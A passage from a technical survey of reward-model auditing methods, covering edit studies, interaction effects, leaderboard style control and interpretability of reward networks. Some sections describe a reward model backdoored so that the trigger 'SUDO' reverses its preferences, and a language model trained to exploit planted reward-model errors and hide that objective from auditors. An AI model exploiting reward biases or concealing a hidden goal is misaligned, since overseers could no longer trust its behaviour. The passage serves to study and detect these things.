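The proof that RATE gives the right answer uses two assumptions. One is additivity, which means the reward is the sum of a part that depends on the attribute and a part that depends on whatever the rewriter changes by accident. Both parts may depend on the prompt, so an attribute can matter more on some prompts than on others, but it can't interact with the accidental changes. Suppose politeness adds 2 points to tidy text and 0.5 to text full of typos. GPT-4o tidies whatever it rewrites, so RATE would give an estimate of 2 even for a dataset of responses full of typos.

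The other assumption is that the rewriter makes the same kinds of accidental change in both directions. This fails in one of the printed examples, where an edit for negative sentiment turned a list of what a criminal justice degree can do into a list of what it cannot do, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the original meaning along with the sentiment, so the error could not cancel, and the score rose to 0.109. This text accounts for about 35% of the total sentiment effect in the ten examples from its dataset.

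Reber and colleagues also define separate effects for responses that originally had the attribute and for those that lacked it. Suppose the scores follow the refusal table and a dataset has equal numbers of refusals and answers. If 80% of the refusals are replies to the harmful prompt and 80% of the answers are replies to the benign one, refusing has an average effect of 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 6 = +3.6 among the refusals and −3.6 among the answers, and the overall ATE is 0. Computing the two effects requires no extra scoring, and a large difference between them is a sign that the effect of refusing varies, though it can also vary when they are equal.

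### Style and correctness in RM-Bench

An edit study can change two attributes at once to test whether they interact. *RM-Bench* has 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "easy" comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, in the three "normal" ones the styles match, and in the three "hard" ones the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

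The first three rows below are from the original 2024 tests. The rest are from *DynaCF* (2026), in which Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model Qwen3 as reward models, with ordinary Bradley-Terry training and with their own method.

| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
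| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Bradley-Terry | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, Bradley-Terry | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 74.2 |

The 2026 models are small and were built to test a training method, so their scores aren't the highest of that year. But they show that ordinary training still produces a strong preference for elaborate answers. SOLAR prefers plainer answers and does best when the correct answer is the plainer one.

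The Skywork model's hard accuracy was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. In safety, its average over all nine comparisons was 95.7%, so its hard accuracy there was at least 3 × 95.7 − 200 = 87.1%. These accuracies can't establish that style matters less to the model's scores in safety, because the same pattern can occur when the effect of style is constant. Suppose an elaborate style adds 1 point on every prompt, while correctness adds 0.5 points in mathematics and 6 in safety. The correct response then loses every hard comparison in mathematics by 0.5 points and wins every one in safety by 5.

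Raw scores would show whether the effects of style and correctness are additive. For a question about Schrödinger's cat, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct answer, 4.47 to the same answer with one wrong word, and 4.66 to the wrong answer with an extra clause. The error lowered the score by 0.01 points, and the extra clause raised it by 0.19. If the two effects are additive, the missing fourth version, the correct answer with the extra clause, should score 4.67. Any other score would show an interaction between style and correctness on that prompt. Averaging the results of this check within each domain would show where style matters more.

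### Edits used in training and attack

DynaCF uses edits to set how much weight each human comparison gets when training a reward model. Simple rules shorten the chosen response, strip its formatting, remove repetition or neutralize its tone. The rules for mathematics and code are stricter and must keep every number. During training, the current reward model scores the edited versions. If the edits greatly change or reverse the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, that comparison gets less weight.

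Liu and colleagues measure the absolute change in the gap, which captures effects that cancel out in the ATE. If removing a list raises the score by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the ATE is 0 but the average absolute change is 2. However, the absolute change doesn't give a direction, and random noise increases it. The paper reports sensitivity by type of cue and for groups of low, medium and high sensitivity, but not by kind of prompt. It also treats every such sensitivity as a shortcut, even though a reward model ought to penalize a version without bullets when the user has asked for a bulleted list.

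When Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity only once, before training, the average on RM-Bench was 66.4%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training. Updating the measurement throughout training raised the average to 73.1%. An effect measured on one version of a reward model may therefore not hold for the next.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds edited responses to the training data. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to identify the attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy, and then improves or degrades one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties, to discourage the reward model from rewarding length or polish for their own sake. The main results are accuracies, not estimates of how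 each attribute affects the reward. On RewardBench, average accuracy rose by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% in safety and 7.2% in reasoning.

Training with tie labels can hide a bias from an additive audit. If the gap between two answers is 3 under their own question and 0 under 999 unrelated ones, their difference in b over all 1,000 is 0.003. Training has then moved nearly all of the preference into the interaction, whatever caused it. A reward model could satisfy every tie label and still score longer answers higher whenever the question is relevant. The absence of a main effect in a crossed audit therefore would not show that Crome had removed the bias, though an edit study under the original questions could.

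*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) edits responses to find cases where a reward model's preference reverses. One kind of edit rewords both responses where the score is most sensitive, without changing their meaning, and repeats until the preference flips or the search is abandoned. Because of this stopping rule, the search can show that a reversal exists, but not how large the effect of rewording is on average. Another kind adds a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. For example, one better response gave August 2, 1776 as the date when the Declaration of Independence was signed, and the experimenters added that it "may be harmful or misleading". Because this edit makes a different change to each response, the shift in the gap between their scores combines two effects.

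The remaining kind of edit changes only the prompt. One study examines a reward model whose training data had been tampered with so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt reverses the model's preference. With the word present, the model prefers "Georgia" to the correct "California" as the state that produces the most peaches. This reversal is pure interaction, since only the prompt has changed. An auditor who tests only ordinary prompts could miss it, no matter how many responses they edit. The study uses a sparse autoencoder to look for signs of such reversals inside the network.

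### Sycophancy as an interaction

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, can arise without sabotage. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* found it widespread among models trained with human feedback, and attributed it partly to human judgements that favour sycophantic responses.

Whether a response agrees with the user depends on what the user has said. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for the true answer, A, and 3 points for agreeing with the user:

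| | Response says A (true) | Response says B (false) | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| User believes A | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| User believes B | 2 | 3 | −1 |

If an edit study changes A to B and both kinds of user are equally common, the average effect is 2 points in favour of the truth. The 3 points for agreement cancel out of this average, because each answer agrees with half of the users. If no prompt states an opinion, the study cannot detect the preference for agreement at all. Yet a language model that starts out giving each answer half the time and is trained on these scores with τ = 2 will give the true answer to 92% of the users who already believe it and to 38% of those who don't.

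The auditor can recover the effect by editing a different attribute, "agrees with the user". RATE allows this because its labels may depend on the prompt as well as the response. Agreeing gains 5 points when the user is right and 1 point when the user is wrong, for an average of 3 if half the users are right. The average still depends on that share. If 90% of the users are right, it is 4.6, which includes some of the reward for accuracy.

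Many audits define attributes in a way that rules out this remedy. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) defines an attribute as a description with a yes-or-no classifier for a piece of text. If that text is only the response, no classifier can identify agreement with the user, because "B is correct" agrees with one user and contradicts another. A classifier could detect flattering phrases such as "Great question!", but those phrases might not affect a reward model's score even if agreeing with the user raises it.

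### Planted biases

An auditor testing for sycophancy knows what to look for, but a reward model might also have preferences that nobody has thought of, in kinds of request that nobody has tested. To build a test case for this, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, listed 52 fictional errors that reward models might make and trained a language model to exploit them. In one, the fictional reward models give high scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there. *Diff Mining* (2026) quotes others that apply only to particular requests, including a penalty for a feature called nullable types in Kotlin programming code, and biases specific to the Swift programming language and to responses in Hindi.

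The language model learned about all 52 errors from invented documents. Further training rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them and for concealing this. It also exploited the other 5, so it had learned a general strategy of doing whatever, according to the documents, reward models score highly.

Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. Three uncovered it, using methods that included analysing the network's internal features, searching the training data, and writing prompts that got around the model's training to conceal the objective. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not uncover it. Finding the common cause was more useful than finding any single bias, because the auditors then knew where to look for the other biases.

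Later work has tried to automate such an audit. *Diff Mining* compares the words a model favours before and after training. On a model with these planted biases, the list of changed words included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", and also "AI", which points to the biases' shared theme. In a transcript published by Anthropic, apparently from an audit of a similar model, an automated investigator lists more than 139 behaviours, including chocolate in savoury recipes and reminders to vote in conversations about philosophy and sewing. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a public version of such a model on which others can test their methods.

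All of these audits examined a language model with false beliefs about reward models. They show that once a model exhibits context-specific habits, auditors can find them, but they don't show how common or how large such biases are in real reward models. The game also gave auditors an unusual advantage because its biases shared a common cause, which real biases need not do.

### A bias in 2% of prompts

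The planted list is useful for working out what a global average would miss. Suppose a reward model adds 4 points to any recipe that contains chocolate, recipes make up 2% of prompts, and mentioning chocolate has no effect elsewhere. An edit study that adds chocolate to responses of every kind finds an ATE of

0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.08

An auditor would probably dismiss an effect of 0.08 points as negligible. With τ = 2, it would raise the share of responses that mention chocolate from 5% to 5.2%. For recipes, the actual effect would raise that share from 5% to 28%.

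The average can even have the wrong sign. If chocolate lowers the score by 0.1 on the other 98% of prompts, where it is usually irrelevant, the ATE is 0.08 − 0.098 = −0.018, which the audit would report as a slight penalty for chocolate.

The small average is also hard to detect. Suppose the effect of the edit varies between cases of the same kind with a standard deviation of 4 points. An auditor who tests only recipes then needs 4 of them for the estimate to be two standard errors from zero, while one who samples from all prompts needs about 10,200. If a bias is confined to a share p of prompts, detecting it in the global average takes roughly 1/p² times as many cases as detecting it in its own context, or 2,500 times as many when p is 2%.

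Testing each context separately requires knowing which contexts to test. An auditor who tries 20 attributes on 50 kinds of prompt runs 1,000 tests, and about 50 will appear significant at the 5% level even if the reward model has no biases. The auditor can guard against these false positives by using the first round to choose candidates and testing those again on new prompts. The extra rewriting is inexpensive. In 2024, Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have 25,000 film reviews rewritten twice.

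### Searching for unknown preferences

Other methods use the reward model's scores to guide the search. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses a language model that writes good responses. At each word, the method considers that model's most likely continuations and picks one that the reward model scores low. This should produce a good response with an undeservedly low score. A second language model, trained on reversed preferences, produces bad responses with high scores. The method needs no list of attributes and works on one prompt at a time, so averaging cannot hide what it finds. But it produces only examples, so someone still has to work out which feature of the text caused the wrong score. It also starts from the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best, so it will miss a bias about recipes if none of those pairs involve recipes.

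In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain why one response to a prompt scored higher than another. The model proposes features that might account for the difference, such as "restates the original equation before solving it". Another language model then adds each feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. He, Wu and colleagues use both the passing and failing proposals to train the explainer further.

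For one reward model, 48% of proposals from the best version of the explainer passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. Across three reward models, the trained explainers' pass rates ranged from 38% to 48%. These rates are well above the 25% expected if edits moved scores up or down at random, but more than half of the proposals still fail.

Requiring both edits to work gives some of the same protection as RATE's second rewrite. If the rewriter improves every text's score by e, adding a feature worth δ changes the score by δ + e and removing it changes the score by −δ + e. The feature passes only if δ is larger than the size of e. But the test ignores the sizes of the two changes, which can be very different. On a question about how many legs a MacBook has, clarifying the context raised the lower response's score by 5.56, while removing the clarification from the higher response lowered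 its score by only 0.33. The lower response had said that a MacBook has four legs, so the clarification was probably worth more there because it helped correct a mistake. The value of a feature depends on the rest of the response, even when the prompt is fixed.

He and colleagues then looked for general preferences of the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They generated explanations for 100 pairs of responses, grouped similar explanations, and had a language model merge the groups and remove any pattern specific to a task or subject. This left 15 global preferences. Removing specific patterns would discard a preference for chocolate in recipes even if the explanations had included it. A sample of 100 can also miss rare contexts. If 2% of prompts ask for recipes, 100 randomly chosen prompts will include none 13% of the time.

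Some of the 15 preferences also seem to conflict. One is for answers that keep to the request, and another is for answers that add background and wider implications. A reward model could have both if each applies to different prompts. In that case, the filter has removed the information an auditor needs most, which is when the reward model prefers a focused answer and when it prefers a broad one. Recording the kind of prompt beside each explanation before grouping them would preserve that information.

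## Regressions on recorded preferences

Edit studies need a reward model that can score new text on demand. Often an auditor has only a file of comparisons that people, or an automated judge, have already made. The usual approach is to describe each response by features, such as its length or its number of bullet points, and to fit a Bradley-Terry model whose reward gap is a weighted sum of feature differences:

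P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K)

Here d_k is the amount by which y₁ exceeds y₂ on feature k. The analyst finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, and reads a positive weight on length, for example, as a preference for long answers. The prompt doesn't appear in the formula, so a feature has the same weight on every prompt.

### One coefficient for two kinds of request

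Suppose every comparison is between a long answer and a short one that are otherwise equally good. When the user wants an explanation, length adds 2 points of reward, and people choose the long answer 88% of the time. When the user asks a factual question, length subtracts 1 point, and they choose the long answer 27% of the time. A regression with length as its only feature can match only the overall share:

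| Requests in the data | Long answer wins (%) | Pooled coefficient on length |
|---|---|---|
| 80% explanations, 20% factual | 76 | +1.14 |
| 30% explanations, 70% factual | 45 | −0.19 |

One analyst would report a clear preference for long answers and the other a slight dislike of them, although people's preferences are the same in both datasets. An interaction term resolves the conflict. Let F be 1 for factual questions and 0 for explanations, and let

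reward gap = w·d + v·d·F

Both datasets now give w = 2 and v = −3, so the effect of length is 2 for explanations and 2 − 3 = −1 for factual questions. But the analyst first has to think of separating explanations from factual questions.

Real data show a milder version of the same thing. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes on answers from chatbots with web search. The coefficient on length was 0.334 over all prompts and 0.156 on factual lookups, which made up about a fifth of the prompts. The pooled coefficient has the right sign for lookups but is about twice their actual coefficient.

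### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

The best-known regression of this kind ranks chatbots. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS started and which now goes by the name Arena, write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous chatbots, and vote. The original ranking gave each chatbot one strength, β. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four style features:

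P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

The list z contains the differences in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases, and γ holds their weights. Each difference is (A − B)/(A + B), rescaled so that the weights are comparable. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as nearly equal, but answers of 20 and 40 do not. β now stands for a chatbot's strength when both answers have the same style, and some ranks moved a long way:

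| Chatbot | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The formula has no interactions, so it gives bullet points the same value in a recipe as in a condolence letter, and it gives a chatbot that is strong at code and weak at poetry a single strength for both. Separate leaderboards for different kinds of prompt partly fix this, because the model is refitted on each category and its coefficients can differ from the overall ones. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports the style coefficients by category and finds that the overall ones were fairly stable over time. For search, Arena treated each combination of chatbot and citation style as a separate competitor, which allows the effect of citation style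 to vary between chatbots.

The benchmark-tracking site LLM Reference reports in *Chatbot Arena* that style control is now the default view of the text leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search leaderboard, however, returned to the plain Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 because style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into head-to-head comparisons. Those votes favoured the answer on the left and chatbots from the same company as the earlier replies in the conversation, so Arena added a term for each bias. The new votes also brought in longer and harder prompts and more coding, which can change the style weights even if voters' preferences have not changed.

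### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval replaces the human voters with a language model, which compares each chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline chatbot. The judge liked long answers, and developers could exploit this. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a model with more structure than Arena's:

P(m beats b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ_m·tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x)

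The first difference compares the general strength of chatbot m with that of the baseline b. Δ is the difference in length and s is its standard deviation, and tanh limits the effect of large differences. γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψ_m is how strongly that difficulty affects chatbot m. After fitting the model, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average over the instructions. The result estimates how often m would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

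This model includes two interactions, which let the effects of length and instruction difficulty vary by chatbot. It has no interaction between length and instruction, so for a given chatbot, an extra paragraph has the same effect on the log-odds whether the instruction is to name a capital city or write an essay.

The correction made the win rate less sensitive to length. Prompting the baseline model to be concise or verbose moved its uncorrected win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its corrected win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places, while several open models with long answers fell eight places. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's ranking did not yet control for style, so the increase suggests that the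 judge had given length more weight than human voters did, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to length.

Dubois and colleagues also found a way to manipulate the regression's estimate. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and estimated a win rate of 25.9% at equal length, when the actual rate was 3.7%. Penalizing large length coefficients reduced the estimate to 12.2%. Answers like these have to be constructed deliberately, but in ordinary data too, a length coefficient picks up the effects of anything that tends to go with length.

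Equal length may also be the wrong comparison. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one chatbot's corrected win rate still varied from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers, and argues that many queries have no well-defined expected length.

### Features extracted from the data

Both leaderboards control for features chosen in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead derived the features from the data. They studied seven datasets: Arena votes, Community Alignment, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers.

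Their method has three steps. A language model turns each response into a list of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses such lists with only a few active entries, learns 32 features of the difference between two responses. About four are active for a typical pair. Another language model then looks at pairs where a feature is strongly active and describes the feature in words, and Movva and colleagues keep the description only if it predicts the feature's values on new pairs. The last step fits, for each feature z_j,

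P(A preferred) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ)

where ℓ is the difference in word count. To make β_j easier to read, they convert it into a change in win rate at constant length.

The effects of several features change sign between datasets. Flippant jokes raise the win rate on Reddit and Arena but lower it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone helps on Arena and hurts on PRISM. A critical stance that stresses harms helps on Reddit and hurts on Community Alignment. Refusing lowers the win rate by 31 percentage points on Arena, the largest effect there. On HH-RLHF, going along with violent or illegal requests lowers it by 14 points.

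A change of sign shows that no single weight describes all the datasets. It doesn't show what caused the change, because the datasets differ in their prompts, their raters and the models that wrote the responses. For refusal, the prompts are probably not the main reason. Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs with the strongest refusals and found that these refusals correctly turned down toxic requests, so people in both datasets were judging responses to requests that a model should refuse, but they judged the refusals differently.

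On Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowers the win rate by 34 points. In the examples, sustainability had nothing to do with the request. The weight is an average over such prompts, so it doesn't show that the annotators dislike environmentalism, and 75% of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices might apply the same penalty when someone asks about sustainable travel.

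Weights also vary between people. Movva and colleagues fitted a separate slope for each Community Alignment annotator, assuming the slopes follow a normal distribution. Most annotators prefer bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs. The slope for this feature varied more between annotators than the slope for any other.

The researchers also included the prompt in the numerical summary, but this didn't improve predictions. They suggest that what the prompt asked for can often be inferred from the response. If so, the features already capture the context, as the response's main effect does in natural data, so the lack of improvement isn't evidence that preferences are additive.

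### When the weighted sum is the reward

Sometimes nobody has to infer the weights, because a developer chose them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, build a safety reward model that rates a response from 0 to 1 on each of ten rules, such as respect for privacy and avoidance of discrimination, and adds up the ratings:

r(x,y) = Σ_k w_k s_k(x,y), with w_k = exp(−H_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(−H_j/τ)

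H_k is the entropy of rule k's ratings, which is highest when the rule gives every rating equally often. The parameter τ (2 by default) sets how much entropy counts against a rule. Li and colleagues chose this formula because rules with high entropy were worse at picking the response people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy across the ten rules was −0.96 on one dataset and −0.84 on another.

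This reward is additive in the rules but not necessarily in the prompt and the response, since each s_k depends on both. Additivity in the rules is still a strong assumption. With equal weights, a response that scores 1 on nine rules and 0 on the tenth gets a reward of 0.9 and ranks above one that scores 0.85 on all ten, however serious the single violation is.

Even here, how much a rule matters depends on its weight multiplied by how much its ratings differ between responses, so the weights alone do not show what the model rewards. A rule that gave every response the same rating would have an entropy of 0 and the largest possible weight, but it would never affect a reward gap.

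Accuracy doesn't single out one set of weights either. On *RewardBench*'s safety tests:

| Weights on the ten rules | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ENCORE | 88.5 |
| Set case by case by a trained network | 86.0 |
| Equal | 85.5 |
| Random, average of three draws | 84.2 |
| One random rule only, average of three draws | 76.4 |

Most of ENCORE's lead over equal weights comes from one of the five tests, where it scores 91.9% and equal weights score 79.4%. With a different starting network, random weights scored 80.6% and equal weights 77.7%. Many quite different sets of weights would fit this model's choices almost as well as its actual weights, which would make those weights hard to recover from the choices.

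### What recorded choices leave open

Features occur together, so a feature's weight depends on what else is in the regression. In LMSYS's model, lists have a weight of 0.111 when the regression includes only formatting features. Adding length cuts this to 0.031, because answers with lists tend to be long. The weight on length, 0.249, might shrink in the same way if someone could measure quality and add it to the regression. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better.

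Some weights are hard to interpret as preferences. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), on a rival leaderboard, found that people favour answers that take longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users take the wait as a sign of careful thought, or that the regression omits a relevant variable. Miroyan and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.285 for citations that support the attached claim and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. People may not check citations, or answers with many citations may be better in other ways. Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational. Survey experiments that randomize attributes, and edits that change one attribute at a time, avoid much of this confounding.

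Raters on these sites also write their own prompts, so different kinds of prompts may come from different kinds of people. If programmers like short answers, a low weight on length for coding prompts could reflect either the task or the raters. The choice of prompt can also make an unpopular trait look popular. When Arena classified answers by tone, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users made requests such as "Roast me".

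Rare contexts supply few comparisons, so estimates of effects within them are imprecise. If 2% of 1,000 comparisons in the length example are factual questions, the analyst has only 20 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of length on those questions runs from about −2 to 0. When comparing datasets, Movva and colleagues reasonably exclude features with a prevalence below 5%, but this would also exclude a preference that appears in only 2% of pairs.

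### Good prediction and the meaning of weights

The best defence of these regressions is that they predict well for their size. Movva and colleagues measured prediction by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering. Their features averaged 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data, so they achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, found that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal in six datasets. If so few concepts account for that much of the signal, a long list of interactions may seem unnecessary.

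But a model can predict well overall and still have a weight with the wrong sign where it matters, because average accuracy, like an average effect over all prompts, barely reflects a rare context. In the length example where 2% of prompts are factual questions, a model that always picks the long answer is right 86.9% of the time, and one with the interaction term is right 87.8% of the time. On the factual questions, the simpler model is right 27% of the time and the other 73%.

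Movva and colleagues have better evidence than prediction for some of their features. Annotators' own written reasons matched at least one of the active features in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones. They also reversed the labels of the 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the changed data scored 46.2% on the safety part of *RewardBench 2*, compared with 8.9% with the original labels and 25% for guessing. This suggests that a reward model learns from those pairs to penalize refusals. That could happen even if refusal itself didn't cause the votes, because a reward model can learn from any feature that predicts them.

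A stricter test of a weight is to fit it on one mix of requests and use it on another. The pooled model fitted to the first row of the length example, where 80% of requests are for explanations, is right 76% of the time on that data. On the second row's data, where 30% of requests are for explanations, it is right 45% of the time, which is worse than chance. The accuracy of the model with the interaction term falls from 85% to 78%.

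## Measurements inside the reward network

A regression on recorded choices uses features that an analyst can find in the text. An auditor who has the reward model's weights can also examine what the network computes to produce a score. Those internal quantities add up to the score, but this does not show that the reward is additive in the text features.

### The linear head

Most reward models end in the linear layer described earlier, r(x,y) = η·φ(x,y) + k, with fixed weights η and a constant k. The summary φ(x,y) is the network's state at the last token of the text. The network builds φ by addition. It starts with e, a list of numbers that stands for the last token, and each layer ℓ adds two more lists. A_ℓ comes from the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and F_ℓ comes from the feed-forward step, which transforms the information already there:

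φ(x,y) = e + Σ_ℓ [A_ℓ(x,y) + F_ℓ(x,y)]

Multiplying by η splits the score among the layers:

r(x,y) = η·e + Σ_ℓ [η·A_ℓ(x,y) + η·F_ℓ(x,y)] + k

Calculating these terms is called component attribution. A network with 32 layers has 64 of them, besides the two constants. Most networks also divide the total by its size before passing it to the head. The sum stays exact if the auditor divides every term by the same number, but the divisor also depends on the prompt and the response.

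A sparse autoencoder gives a second sum, over features that a person may be able to name. It approximates φ by a few active features, each with a fixed direction d_i and an activation f_i(x,y) that measures how strongly the feature is present:

φ(x,y) ≈ d₀ + Σ_i f_i(x,y)·d_i

r(x,y) ≈ Σ_i ω_i f_i(x,y) + constant, with ω_i = η·d_i

The weight ω_i is the same for every text, and an auditor can calculate it without running the model. The formula applies to features of the network's last state. A feature from an earlier layer also affects the score through later layers, and ω_i does not include that effect.

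### Fixed weights and changing activations

These sums divide a score among parts of the network, rather than among pieces of the input as Shapley values do. Each part has already combined the prompt with the response. The attention step at the last token draws on both, and the weight it gives each word depends on the other words.

Two features are enough to reproduce the refusal table. Let f₁ be 1 when the prompt is benign, let f₂ be 1 when the response suits the request, and let both be 0 otherwise. Then

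r = −3 + 1·f₁ + 6·f₂

gives +3 for refusing the harmful prompt, −3 for complying with it, −2 for refusing the benign one and +4 for answering it. The score is exactly additive in the features, with fixed weights, and yet the interaction between prompt and response still makes up 97% of its variance. All of that interaction is inside f₂.

An auditor can find which features contribute to the interaction by recording their activations during a crossed experiment. The reconstructed score is a weighted sum of activations, so its four-term split is the weighted sum of the activations' splits. If c_i(x,y) is the interaction in the activation f_i, then the interaction in the reconstructed score is Σ_i ω_i c_i(x,y). In the example, f₁ contributes only a prompt offset and f₂ only an interaction.

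### Swapping components

A component's share of the sum may not show what the score would be without it, even for a single prompt. *reward-lens* tested this in April 2026 on two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, using about 695 response pairs from *RewardBench* for each.

Attribution ranked the last feed-forward step among the ten largest contributors to the reward gap in at least 192 of 200 pairs, for both models and every category of pair in the results table. In the Skywork model, the gap typically reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers.

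The test then replaced one component's output for the better response with its output for the worse response, and measured how much the score changed. Repeating this for all 64 components gives a ranking to compare with the ranking by attribution. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two agree perfectly:

| Pair tested | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
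| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward step had the largest attribution, 5.60 points, but swapping it barely changed the score. Swapping the first feed-forward step changed the score by 30.31 points.

The library's author explains this by redundancy, arguing that other pathways can make up for a late component but later layers cannot recover what an early one fails to supply. The claim about early components is plausible, because direct attribution counts only what a component adds to the final state and ignores its influence on later layers. But redundancy can't explain the result for the last feed-forward step, because only the normalisation and the head follow it, so no later component can compensate. Swapping its output at the last token should change the sum by the full 5.60 points.

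The swapping procedure is a likelier explanation. When two responses differ in length, the library copies activations only up to the length of the shorter one. If the better response is longer, the swap never reaches its last token, which is the only one the head reads, so swapping the last feed-forward step has no effect. If the better response is shorter, its last token receives an activation from the middle of the other text. The early swaps are suspect too. A change of 30 points is almost five times the average reward gap on helpfulness pairs, 6.4, so the swap probably scrambled the computation instead of only removing the difference between the responses.

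The correlations may also be weaker because the attribution formula leaves out the final normalisation and, for ArmoRM, uses a plain average instead of weights that vary with the prompt.

This test used only three of the 695 pairs, the first in each of three categories, so each mean summarises three pairs. A full set of swaps takes about half an hour per pair, and running all 695 would have taken about two weeks for each model. The results are a good reason not to treat attribution as a measure of cause, but they are weak evidence about how much the two differ in general. Each pair appears under only one prompt, so the results also don't show whether a component's role changes with context.

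*reward-lens* also added directions for concepts such as agreement and confidence to the network's state. In the Skywork model, the score rose in a nearly straight line as the added amount grew. By default, the library adds directions at the last layer, where a linear head guarantees a straight line apart from the effect of normalisation. Confidence and hedging both raised the score, although they are near opposites, so the directions may partly reflect something the example texts shared. Agreement raised it most, by about 1 point per unit, yet in two test pairs the same model strongly penalised flattering agreement with a false claim. The author interprets this to mean that the model rewards correct agreement and penalises flattery. If so, the effect of agreeing depends on what the user said, and one direction with one slope can't represent it.

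### ArmoRM's nineteen objectives

ArmoRM was an early attempt to make the sum readable by design. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained nineteen linear heads on one network. Each predicts a rating from an existing dataset, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety or the readability of code. A second, smaller network reads only the prompt and produces nineteen weights, which are never negative and sum to 1. The score is

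r(x,y) = Σ_k g_k(x)·[s_k(x,y) − λ_k s_verb(x,y)]

where s_k is the score on objective k, g_k(x) is its weight for this prompt, and s_verb is the score for verbosity. Most objectives correlated strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues chose each λ_k to bring that correlation to zero on a reference dataset.

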